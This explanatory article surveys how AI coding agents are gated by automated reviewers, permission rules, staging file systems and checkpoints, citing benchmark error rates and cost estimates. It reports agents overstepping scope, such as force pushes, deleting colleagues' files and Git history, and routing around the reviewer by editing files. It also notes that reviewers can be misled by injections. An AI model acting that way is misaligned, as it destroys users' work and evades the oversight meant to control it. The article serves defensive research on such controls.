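OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer with a narrower role. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, and the reviewer checks only requests that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as writing outside the permitted folders or using a blocked network connection. A mistaken approval can therefore cause harm outside the sandbox, and the reviewer does not check deletions that the sandbox already permits.

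Codex's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. It gets the agent's visible messages and the results of relevant tool calls, and it can run read-only checks, so it could in principle find out who owns a file the agent wants to delete. It also reads material that Anthropic withholds from its reviewer because an agent or attacker might use it to mislead the reviewer.

Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which may deny it again.

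*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Most of the reduction in interruptions came from the sandbox.

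On synthetic test cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run remote code or send data out. The second figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes other categories, such as destructive deletion and data tampering, which matter most for files. Trębacz and colleagues say that when the reviewer allowed injections in these categories, it was mainly because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. They also found cases in which the reviewer could be misled, and they don't present it as a security guarantee.

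Cursor and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, have both adopted similar designs. Qwen Code's two-stage reviewer also works without tool results.

Users don't always know when a reviewer is deciding for them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June. In the Claude chatbot, the researchers set a tool to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. They concluded that a model sometimes approved actions under that setting, and they found no way to turn off model approval while keeping the tool. Codex had an explicit switch for model approval, but it applied to every tool in the session.

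### Error rates from March 2026

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. Its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Anthropic measured both when it described auto mode in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
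|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms by about 95%, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions in which an agent went too far.

The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample may also be unrepresentative. The cases came from Anthropic employees' sessions in which someone refused the action or flagged it later, so they exclude any actions that nobody noticed. The reviewer has since been switched to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.

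To see what these rates mean in practice, suppose an agent requests 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. Nobody has published the real proportion of dangerous actions.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions that run (of 10) | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmless actions blocked (of 9,990) | 849 | 40 |

With both stages, the reviewer blocks about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, and lets about two dangerous actions run. Five out of six blocks are false alarms, even though the reviewer allows 99.6% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage lets through one more dangerous action but prevents about 800 false alarms. That is worthwhile if the extra action overwrites a scratch file, but not if it deletes the only copy of a contract.

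The number of blocks is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer prevents harm. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and takes this as a sign that auto mode is "doing real work". If dangerous actions are as rare as in the example, most of those blocks could have been mistakes. The mistaken blocks would still have done little damage, because the agent can usually try another approach.

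### Mistaking a related request for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request). The agent decides to tidy the pull request's history and requests a force push, which overwrites the version on the server and can discard other people's work. The user's request is related to the push, but the user never agreed to overwrite anything. Anthropic tried to correct this error by changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

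Under the current documentation, a user can clear a block only by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action, so the next force push needs a new approval. It is less clear whether the reviewer applies these rules consistently.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its release. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up branches and stored files. Each request has a clear goal but leaves out something important, such as exactly which items the agent may touch. An answer key defines the permitted targets.

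Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond those targets, partly because edits inside the project were exempt from review. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file, and 36.8% of all actions that changed something skipped the reviewer this way. Even among the 160 actions the reviewer did judge, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

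Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Anthropic's figure comes from a small set of cases from its own staff, and theirs comes from requests designed to be difficult, so neither is a general error rate.

### When the user's limits are missing

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions respectively. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

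The reviewers often lacked the information they needed, which makes these results less damning than they look. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result, so a person with the same information couldn't have known the rule either. A cautious reviewer could still have blocked the action because the request left its limits unclear. Anthropic's instructions also treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

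Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and resubmitted the same actions to the reviewers.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
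| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell sharply. Claude Code's percentages are based on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and the reviewer judged them inconsistently, missing 13, 10 and 16 in three rounds with the original requests. The table gives 67% rather than 54% because it uses the round with 16 misses, not the one with 13.

Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. With the original requests, 91 of 384 runs ended with out-of-scope changes. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Users may therefore prevent more out-of-scope changes by saying "delete only my files from the `drafts` folder" than by choosing a better reviewer. Real users won't match these results exactly, because Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key and so left out none of the limits.

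Switching to a larger reviewer model from the same company did not reliably reduce misses. Codex and Qwen Code showed no reduction. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the larger model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage of review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of banking and messaging tasks, the same change raised the number of authorised actions blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

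Once the limits were clear, the remaining errors came from how the reviewers were designed. Claude Code's and Qwen Code's reviewers missed some job cancellations because the command contained only an ID number, and the owner's name was in a tool result they didn't receive. In a test that used the same procedure for ten model settings, adding tool results reduced misses on such cancellations from 60% to 4%. Yang and colleagues didn't test tool results containing planted instructions, so this doesn't show that Anthropic should stop withholding tool results from its reviewer.

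Codex's reviewer could see the tool results but sometimes approved actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. In one run where the limits were stated, it approved 16 of 30 such actions because it judged their risk medium, while it blocked all 46 that it judged high-risk. Its explanations usually mentioned that the effect was small or reversible. This fits OpenAI's aim of blocking serious harm, but a user who has said "only my files" may not want a colleague's file deleted even if someone could restore it.

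### Same action, different permission

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers can recognise authorisation when given the evidence. They wrote 50 scenarios and presented each operation in four contexts, two permitted and two forbidden. A refund, for example, is permitted while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. A reviewer that always approves or always blocks gets half of the cases wrong.

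The test covered eight models and safety filters, none of which was the built-in reviewer of a coding agent. Two answered all 160 test cases correctly. Others did poorly, including a general content-safety filter that allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. Checking for harmful content is different from checking for permission, since an ordinary refund can still be unauthorised.

The two perfect scores are compatible with the AmPermBench results because some models can apply a clear statement of permission, but users seldom write one. A reviewer then has to infer what they permit from a phrase like "clean up".

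Jing and colleagues also found that a high number of blocks can hide a broken reviewer. When they asked a smaller model for a detailed structured answer, it failed to give a usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases. The system blocked all of these, so it appeared very safe. Forcing the output into the right format fixed the unusable answers and made it possible to see how well the model judged permission.

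On 1,215 requests from public access-control examples, the best reviewing model wrongly approved one. Requiring a second model to agree removed that error but rejected an additional 171 legitimate requests. This might be worthwhile for irreplaceable files, but in routine work it would push people towards turning the protection off.

### The comparison with manually approved sessions

In August, Anthropic supported the new default with data from real use as well as its experiment with paid testers. The real-use data came from Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it.

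Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant a score of at least seven on a ten-point scale, where seven corresponds to something like deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic found that auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level it tested.

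These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. Suppose six of 10,000 manual sessions and six of 10,000 auto-mode sessions involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the risk per session is the same. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

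The users weren't randomly assigned either. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and people who chose it may have had different tasks, habits or projects from those who kept manual approval. Auto-mode sessions were also longer, which gives an agent more chances to cause harm and could make auto mode look worse in the comparison. The results are consistent with auto mode preventing damage but can't establish that it does. Anthropic also hired outside testers to attack auto mode, and changes based on their findings reduced the reviewer's miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

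### Default use and high-stakes changes

The argument for making auto mode the default depends on what people would otherwise do. Anthropic's paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than its automated reviewer, and a quarter of interactive sessions already started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. For those sessions, a reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions is much better than no reviewer.

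Anthropic says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That situation differs from the experiment in which people did so badly. Someone about to change a live database usually expects risk and knows what the change should do, while a tester answering the fiftieth prompt of a coding session may not be paying attention.

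Users can combine manual approval with an automated reviewer by adding ask rules for the few actions they want to check themselves. These rules still produce a prompt in auto mode, and the reviewer checks shell commands that the rules don't match.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although the agent can still ask when the user's instructions call for it. This makes long tasks smoother, but the AmPermBench results suggest that the agent often needs to ask about scope. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the limits are uncertain, but they didn't measure how many questions this would take.

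Auto mode is the default in interactive terminal and VS Code sessions, and in late October Anthropic began making it the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans as well. Claude Code jobs that run without a user present start in Manual mode, and any action that needs approval fails unless the user has arranged approval in advance. OpenAI's May 2026 documentation for Codex lists the user as the default reviewer, so Auto-review runs only if someone turns it on.

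## Staged changes, snapshots and undo

Permission rules, prompts and automated reviewers all act before a command runs, when its effect on the user's files is still uncertain. Another approach is to let the agent make changes the user can reverse, then ask the user once at the end which to keep. The user can then check a list of the files a script deleted, so nobody has to predict them beforehand.

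Most current tools let the agent change the real files, and they save earlier versions in case the user wants to go back. Staging is stricter because it keeps the agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. The difference matters most when nobody notices a mistake, because a saved version helps only if the user spots the damage while that version still exists.

### What each kind of undo restores

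| Method | What it can restore | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version control, such as Git | Committed versions of the files it tracks | Uncommitted work, ignored files and everything outside the repository |
| Desktop trash | Files that someone deleted in the file manager | Overwritten files, and files deleted with a shell command such as `rm` |
| Harness checkpoints | Usually, files that the agent changed with its built-in tools | In many harnesses, changes made through the shell |
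| File-system snapshots | A chosen folder tree or a whole disk at one moment | Later work, including the user's own |
| Backups | Files as they were at the last backup | Anything newer |

Most harness makers tell users to fall back on Git. Zhong and colleagues point out that the files people tell Git to ignore are often sensitive or very large. An agent can also delete Git's history, as Antipov's did. Extending Git to every file an agent can reach would be slow, because Git has to scan folders for changes and store a separate copy of each changed file.

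Git can also provide a simple form of staging. OpenAI's Codex app has a mode that puts the agent's changes in a worktree, a second working copy of the repository. The user can then accept or revert all or part of the changes. However, a worktree is only another folder, so a command that names a path outside it still acts on the real file unless a sandbox blocks the command.

ZFS and Btrfs, two file systems with built-in snapshots, record changes whichever program made them, so they also cover changes made through the shell. But a snapshot doesn't separate the agent's changes from anyone else's, so restoring one from before a bad command may also discard an hour of the user's own writing. *EvoUndo* (2026), a study of agents that modify their own harness, counts restoring the full snapshot as a failed undo because it also removes valid later changes. People with existing data on another file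 system would also have to migrate it first.

A backup on a separate device can survive the loss of the whole disk, but restoring from it takes work. The backup may also turn out to be unusable, as the Swedish broadcaster TV4 discovered too late.

### Checkpoints in the harness

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt. The user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

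These checkpoints cover only changes that the agent makes with its file editing tools. They miss most edits by subagents and any changes made by shell commands, so restoring a checkpoint won't bring back files the agent deleted with `rm`. A restore also skips files that are links. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control.

VS Code has similar gaps. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse terminal commands, network requests or deployments. The editor also writes the agent's edits to disk without staging them, so the user can test the changed program straight away. It marks these edits as pending and shows "Keep" and "Undo" buttons beside them, but "Keep" only clears the mark.

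GitHub has tried two designs for Copilot's command-line agent. In May 2026, GitHub described a Git snapshot of the whole workspace before each prompt. Going back reversed the effects of shell commands, but it also reversed the user's own edits and deleted every file created since, and the user couldn't undo the rewind. By September, GitHub was describing a version that restores only the files Copilot changed and skips any that the user has edited since. (A warning on the same page still describes the old behaviour.)

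The newer version is much safer for the user's own work, but if more than 500 files change in one turn, it saves none of that turn's changes. A deletion on the scale of Antipov's would far exceed that limit.

Some harnesses make checkpoints only when the user approves an action. Google's *Checkpointing* explains that Gemini CLI copies the project's files into a hidden Git repository when the user approves a file edit, if the user has turned the feature on. Tabnine's command-line agent also ties checkpoints to approvals. Tabnine says that it makes none for shell commands or in the mode that runs everything without asking. Users who turn off prompts therefore also lose the ability to undo, although they need it more. Salesforce's Agentforce coding agent instead creates a checkpoint after every tool use, including commands.

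Saving all these versions takes disk space. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* says that its Hermes Agent now leaves checkpoints off by default because most users never go back to one and the storage adds up. Storage is a real concern, but rare use is a weak reason to turn checkpoints off, because people seldom restore backups either, and those are still worth keeping.

### How YoloFS stages a change

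YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, sits on top of the computer's ordinary file system. Every command the agent runs reaches the disk through YoloFS, so it handles a deletion the same way whether the agent used `rm` or a Python script. It consists of a Linux kernel component and a command-line program, and it works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI.

YoloFS keeps three things:

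- A separate store holds the contents of every file that the agent creates or changes.
- A tree maps each path the agent has affected to its current version. That version can be a file in the store, a file on the real disk or nothing at all, if the agent deleted it.
- A journal records each change to the tree, in order.

Suppose a folder contains `contract.txt`, `draft.txt` and `notes.txt`. The agent decides to replace the contract with an improved draft, and makes the change in three steps.

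| Agent's action | What the agent finds in the folder | What the tree records | What is on the real disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites `draft.txt` | The new draft, the contract and the notes | `draft.txt` is stored file 1 | All three original files |
| Deletes `contract.txt` | The new draft and the notes | `contract.txt` is also absent | All three original files |
| Renames `draft.txt` to `contract.txt` | The new text under the name `contract.txt`, and the notes | `contract.txt` is stored file 1, and `draft.txt` is absent | All three original files |

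The agent can keep working with the new contract as if it were real. When the user reviews the session, YoloFS works out the net effect from the journal and reports that `draft.txt` is gone and `contract.txt` has changed. If she commits, YoloFS puts the stored file in place as `contract.txt` and removes the draft. If she aborts, it discards the staged changes and leaves the original contract in place. She can also decide later. The agent can't commit or abort, because the kernel part rejects those requests from the agent's processes.

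YoloFS can quickly rename a file that the agent hasn't changed, since its tree just points the new name at the old file. OverlayFS, a standard part of Linux that some projects use to stage agents' work, copies the whole file first, which is slow for a large video. In a test that applied and built a series of changes to the Linux kernel's source code, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary file system, apart from an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

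Staging is inconvenient because the user's other programs still read the old files until she commits the changes. She can't, for example, open the new contract in her usual word processor to check it first.

### Snapshots and self-correction

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files that command changed. If the agent changes a stored file again, YoloFS writes a new copy and keeps the old one. The agent can go back to any snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in the journal, so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.

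Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would use this to correct themselves. They prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as running a code formatter or cleaning up build files, also did hidden damage. The harmful step was in a single readable script in three projects, in a script that other files called in five, and in a compiled program with no source code in the last three. The researchers gave the agent no hint to look for trouble.

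Claude Code with YoloFS detected the damage and reversed it in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one, a program that was supposed to check code for errors deleted two files. The agent wrote that this "seems unusual for a linting tool" and restored the previous snapshot.

The agent accepted the damage in the other three tasks because the changes looked like part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but considered it a normal part of deployment. Another script replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and a third reset configuration files. The changes were all still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the experiment didn't test whether users would.

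Without YoloFS, Claude Code and Copilot each let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. Gemini let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked to run the commands outside its sandbox, but its prompts didn't mention the hidden effects, so Zhong and colleagues counted these cases as neither prevented nor failed.

The result is encouraging, but eleven invented tasks can't show how often agents would catch real mistakes. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. This gave the plain agents a fair chance to read the scripts first, but it also kept the list of changed files so short that anything odd would stand out. A real build may create thousands of files, and two missing ones would be harder to notice.

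The comparison also combines two advantages, because YoloFS gave the agent both a list of changes and a way to reverse them. A harness without staging could supply the list alone. An agent might then notice the damage just as often, but it would still need a copy of the files to repair it.

### Permission for a file instead of a command

Undo doesn't help when an agent reads a password, so YoloFS has to stop that kind of access beforehand. It uses what Zhong and colleagues call progressive permission, in which the user sets rules for paths as needed. A path can have one of five policies.

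| Policy | Reading or running a file | Changing a file |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, staged |
| Write-ask | Goes ahead | Prompt |
| Read-only | Goes ahead | Refused |
| Ask | Prompt | Prompt |
| Deny | Refused | Refused |

A path without its own rule takes the policy of the nearest folder above it that has one. For example, a user might choose "ask" for her home directory, "allow" for the project inside it and "read-only" for the project's `signed` folder. The agent could then rewrite drafts without asking. It could also read the signed contracts, including any in subfolders of `signed`, but it couldn't change them. To make an exception for one subfolder, she would give that subfolder its own rule.

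When a command tries to access a path that needs a decision, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. If the user agrees, the command continues, and if she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses the access. Landlock and Bubblewrap can't pause a command this way.

The user can also turn her answer into a rule. In the earlier `sed -i` example, YoloFS would prompt her about the one file outside the project, and a stored answer would apply to that file whether the agent next used `sed` or Python. The agent can't change the rules or answer its own prompts. But a path doesn't explain why a program needs the file, so a user prompted about an unfamiliar settings file may still have to guess.

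Zhong and colleagues measured how often the agents needed the user on 112 routine tasks. Each task was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file inside the project, outside it or through a link. A test program stood in for the user, allowing every request and choosing "don't ask again" when that option was available.

| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini |
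|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions per task, inside the project | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Outside the project | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Through a link | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| All tasks | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions in Claude Code, but Codex had just as few without staging any changes. Codex still applies a mistaken deletion inside the project directly to the real files, so the reason to choose YoloFS over Codex is to be able to recover from such mistakes.

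These figures leave out the final review because the researchers counted only the moments when the agent couldn't continue without the user, and it can continue without a commit. If each of these one-step tasks had ended with its own review, YoloFS would have needed about 1.4 interactions per task, more than plain Claude Code. The saving should be much larger in a long session, where one review can cover hundreds of operations, but the experiment didn't include any long sessions.

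Both experiments used software from early 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and Copilot, GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI. Claude Code prompted for most shell commands at the time, so the gap in interruptions would probably be smaller in auto mode.

### Emails, bookings and running programs

YoloFS stages only files. If the agent sends an email or deletes a record on a server, aborting the session won't undo either action. Several research systems from 2026 try to extend undo beyond the disk.

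*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether they can be reversed. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee, if a later step fails. It can't take back an email, so it holds the message until the bookings have succeeded and meanwhile reports it to the agent as queued.

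In a test of irreversible messages, Atomix released all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones. This depends on someone having correctly labelled email as irreversible when connecting the tool. Atomix also doesn't check whether sending a message is a good idea, so a mistaken email would go out once the steps before it had succeeded.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds messages and stages file changes, then checks the whole task before releasing either. This check can catch problems that no single step reveals. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log and then send the summary to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but Cordon tracks where the summary came from and can block the message.

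Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks in the team's own test before they took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. The team built the 45 tasks by combining nine types of defence with five types of risk that Cordon was designed to catch, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Chen and colleagues also accept that once a message is sent, the system can only record it and help with the aftermath.

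Undo can also be incomplete on the user's own machine. If someone restores a database's files while the database program is running, the program's memory still reflects the newer state. *DeltaBox* (2026) therefore restores files and running programs together. *AgentRewind* (2026) also takes the agent's conversation back to the earlier point, but keeps a note of the failed attempt so the agent can use what it learned.

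Undo features are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had a way to reverse outside effects. For now, recovering a deleted business record usually depends on the service that holds it.

### Reviewing a large batch

Staging replaces many small decisions with one large one, which the user can also get wrong. The YoloFS experiments had no human participants, so they don't show how well users review staged changes. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people reviewing finished code missed hidden defects. A missing folder is easier to see than a subtle bug, but not when it is in the middle of a list of 3,000 changed files.

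Limiting the number of files a command can delete could help with the worst cases. In one of Cordon's tests, a clean-up command stayed inside the permitted folder but deleted far more files than the policy allowed, and Cordon discarded the deletions before they took effect. The same check could have stopped Antipov's script, though he was using Windows and YoloFS runs only on Linux.

A limit on the number of deletions won't stop an agent from deleting one important file, such as a signed contract. If the user already knows which files she must keep, making their folder read-only is safer than relying on her to spot one name in the final list.

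## When a prompt is worth the delay

Every permission prompt takes some of the user's time, and most prompts concern harmless actions. A prompt is still worth having if it prevents more loss than it costs, which a simple inequality can estimate. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × r

- p is the chance that the action is harmful.
- d is the chance that the reviewer, a person or a model, catches a harmful action.
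- L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
- c is the cost of the check.
- f is the chance that the reviewer refuses a harmless action.
- r is the cost of that refusal.

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents, and the right side is its average cost.

### A worked example

The true values of p and L are unknown, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose an agent wants to run a command that has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $2,000 of damage. An engineer whose time costs $100 an hour spends 15 seconds on the prompt, which costs about $0.42. If she catches 13.6% of harmful commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the prompt prevents $0.27 of damage on average. The prompt therefore isn't worth the delay, even if she never refuses a harmless command.

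Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, which would prevent $1.78 in losses. If each automated check costs one cent, the reviewer blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and each mistaken block costs 50 cents, the total cost is about 1.2 cents per action.

| Loss if the action is harmful | Human prompt prevents (cost $0.42) | Automated check prevents (cost $0.012) |
|---|---|---|
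| $20, for a change the user can undo | $0.003: not worthwhile | $0.018: barely worthwhile |
| $2,000 | $0.27: not worthwhile | $1.78: worthwhile |
| $200,000, for deleting a production database | $27.20: worthwhile | $178: worthwhile |

Even a person who caught every harmful command would prevent only two cents of loss, on average, by reviewing the $20 change. Asking about the production database is worth the delay even if the person reviewing it is very inattentive.

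The human prompt narrowly fails at $2,000. It would break even at one harmful command in 650 instead of one in 1,000, and nobody knows p precisely enough to tell those rates apart. The result for the automated check is much more robust. At one cent a check, it would pass even if the reviewer caught only one harmful command in 100.

Asking a person to approve an action adds less when an automated reviewer has already allowed it. The reviewer misses 11% of harmful commands, and testers caught about 5% of those. If a harmful command would do $2,000 of damage, the extra prompt prevents about one cent of loss on average. At $200,000 it prevents $1.14, which is still worth 15 seconds of a person's time. This fits Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes production changes by hand.

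Fifteen seconds is also a rough figure. Yan's participants spent 142.1 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. When an automated reviewer cut the number of prompts by 44%, to ten, the total time fell by only 16%, to 120.0 seconds, or 12 seconds each. Standing rules didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them. None of these figures include the effort of returning to interrupted work, because Yan's participants had no other work to do.

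Mistaken refusals of harmless actions can also change the result. Suppose each one costs $5. With the timings and error rates from Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a short description of the action saves three cents more than it costs when the potential loss is $2,000, while a fuller prompt that also states the action's combined effect costs 12 cents more than it saves. At $20,000, the fuller prompt is clearly better. Harnesses should therefore use their most detailed prompts only for actions that could do serious damage.

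### Tired users and waiting agents

The inequality treats each prompt separately, but approval fatigue can make later prompts less effective. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 routine prompts. With the same one-in-1,000 risk, a prompt about deleting the production database would therefore prevent an average loss of $34 early in the session, but only $10 after the routine prompts. Those 50 prompts cost $21 in time and another $24 in lost protection, or about $0.90 each instead of $0.42. This assumes that the earlier prompts caused the decline, which Anthropic's data can't prove.

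A prompt can also leave the agent idle. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If it had stopped for approval at 10:05 p.m., it might have done nothing until morning.

If losing the night's work costs $50, even the prompt about the production database is not worth the delay, because it prevents at most $34 in losses. A rule that refuses the deletion and lets the agent continue with something else would usually be better. Waiting matters less during the day if the user has other things to do. The Nuro engineer, for example, runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed.

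### Measured effects on speed

Anthropic reports that auto mode users among Team and Enterprise adopters ship about 25% more pull requests. Vorwerck adds that, across all use of Claude Code, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

An agent that works nine times longer without interruption doesn't necessarily finish nine times as much. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day, at 15 seconds each, spends 25 minutes on them, or about 5% of an eight-hour day, so saving that time can't by itself explain a 25% increase in output. The rest could come from agents no longer waiting, from users concentrating better, or from differences between the people who adopted auto mode and those who didn't.

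Those differences could be large. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, a study by Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), followed Microsoft engineers during the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers who already created at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none, and 31% higher odds of continuing to use it. If busy engineers are also more likely to choose auto mode, its users would ship more pull requests than other engineers even if the mode had no effect.

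In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between types of work explained only 2.1%. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review.

The Microsoft study is the nearest outside evidence on speed. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that engineers who adopted the tools merged 24.0% more pull requests than they would have otherwise (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), based on the output of engineers who used neither tool. But the study measured the effect of adopting a command-line agent at all, so the similarity to Anthropic's 25% is a coincidence.

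Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's output across weeks with different levels of agent use. Compared with weeks when they didn't use an agent, engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50.1% more when they used one on five or more. This comparison removes stable differences between people, although heavy-use weeks may have included easier tasks. Merged pull requests are an imperfect measure of output, since splitting work into smaller pieces raises the count. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

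Letting an agent work without interruption isn't always useful, because an agent that has misunderstood a request can do more of the wrong thing before anyone corrects it. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' coding-agent sessions, people pushed back on the agent's work after about 46% of their requests.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on individual and Team plans before Enterprise plans, so researchers could compare how output changed on each plan, counting everyone regardless of the mode they chose. This would be fairer than comparing people who chose auto mode with people who declined it, though the plans also have different kinds of customers.

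### When customers switch back

Anthropic chose the customers in Vorwerck's article, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about users in general. The cases where they limit auto mode are more informative. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he checks each comment before it is posted. Nuro's engineers also set rules that deny the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletions.

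A cloud engineer at Gusto, the payroll company, turns off auto mode when a session involves production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be, an informal version of the inequality. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails.

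Some developers focus their attention on actions that could cause large losses or that they can't undo. Many others want the same. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Ambiguous instructions make a harmful misunderstanding more likely, and 57% wanted the agent to check in then too.

### Approving a plan

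A user can also approve a plan before the agent starts, instead of approving each action. This helps when the agent has misunderstood the task, which is the problem developers most often step in to correct. A five-minute review costs $8.33, as much as 20 prompts of 15 seconds each, but it is worthwhile if it prevents an hour of work in the wrong direction.

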